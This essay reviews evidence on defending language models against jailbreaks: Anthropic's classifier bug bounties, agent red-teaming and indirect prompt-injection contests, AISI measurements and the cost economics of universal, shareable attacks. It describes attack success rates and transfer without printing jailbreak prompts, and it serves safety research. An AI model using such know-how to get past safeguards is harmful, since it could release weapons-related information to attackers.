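A later version of Anthropic's classifier defence lowered the success rate of a fixed collection of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a Claude model guarded by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the task. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

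The low success rate on the fixed collection didn't rule this out, because an average over thousands of jailbreaks is a poor guide to the best one an attacker could find. Attacking the demo was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants got immediate grades on their answers, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that people could keep working on the same target.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four generations of the system. It classes an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

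| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production traffic refused | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
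| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production version's first check uses internal activations that the chatbot has already computed, so it needs almost no extra compute. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at roughly 1% of that used to run the chatbot. In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak.

The savings in compute are clear, but the counts of vulnerabilities are too small to rank the later systems. If the production version were only as robust as the one before it, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the first system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. (Both figures treat attempts as independent, but people build on their earlier attempts.) The results also depend on who the attackers are, since nobody in the bounty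 programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Size and capability

Sharma and colleagues also provide some direct evidence on size. They trained classifiers from five sizes of one model family on the same amount of data, and the larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of false alarms. Among the classifiers that screen prompts, larger ones also had a smaller generalisation gap on held-out jailbreaks. This is one of the few results in which size seems to help protection extend to unseen attacks, but the researchers used fixed jailbreaks and did not search for new ones against each size.

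Public competitions let people search for attacks that work. In the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, across 22 models. Over 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour. In a follow-up test with a selected set of the attacks, the success rate against most models approached 100% within ten queries. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest.

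A later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), compared models from several developers. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of chats with Opus 4.5, 1.0% with Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% with Haiku 4.5. But across all the models, the correlation between attack success and scores on a test of scientific knowledge was only −0.31, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). The paper concludes that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability.

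Even a 0.5% success rate is not very reassuring against a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, found a similarly weak link. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that capability scores account for about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and attributes the improvements in safety to engineering investment instead.

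None of these comparisons shows whether adversarial training carries over to unseen attacks better in larger models. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their models or how much adversarial training each received, and the contests did not include versions of the models trained without it. Opus may be more robust than Haiku because it is larger, because Anthropic trained it differently, or both. Developers have released newer models since the March 2026 results.

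### Is it enough to raise the attacker's cost?

A common reply is that a defence can be useful even if someone can break it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but that the expert time needed to jailbreak a model for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies says it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an improvement between model generations, but the comparison covers only two models and one kind of request. According to Davies, other harmful requests still took about 10 minutes.

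How much the extra time helps depends on how often an attacker can reuse the result. If finding an attack costs C, each use costs c and the attack works n times, the average cost per use is

$$\frac{C}{n}+c$$

At $200 an hour, seven hours of expert time costs $1,400, which may deter someone who wants one answer. But if the attack is universal and people share it, the discovery cost falls to $1.40 per use over 1,000 uses. An attacker who has to run GCG again for each input spends C every time, but attacks that transfer between requests, or even between models as in the agent contest, avoid that repeated expense.

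A developer can also limit n by noticing an attack and retraining against it, as in the rapid-response experiments. The more widely people share a jailbreak, the sooner the developer is likely to see it. A defence that takes hours to break therefore works better alongside monitoring than alone. Monitoring doesn't help with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run where the developer can't see them. Davies reports that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

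A jailbreak that gets past a defence may also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks that evade the earlier classifiers, Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

The reply is strongest where each successful attack does limited harm, as with spam, because making attacks harder then directly reduces the total harm. It is weaker for biological or chemical weapons, where one determined attacker may be enough to cause severe harm.
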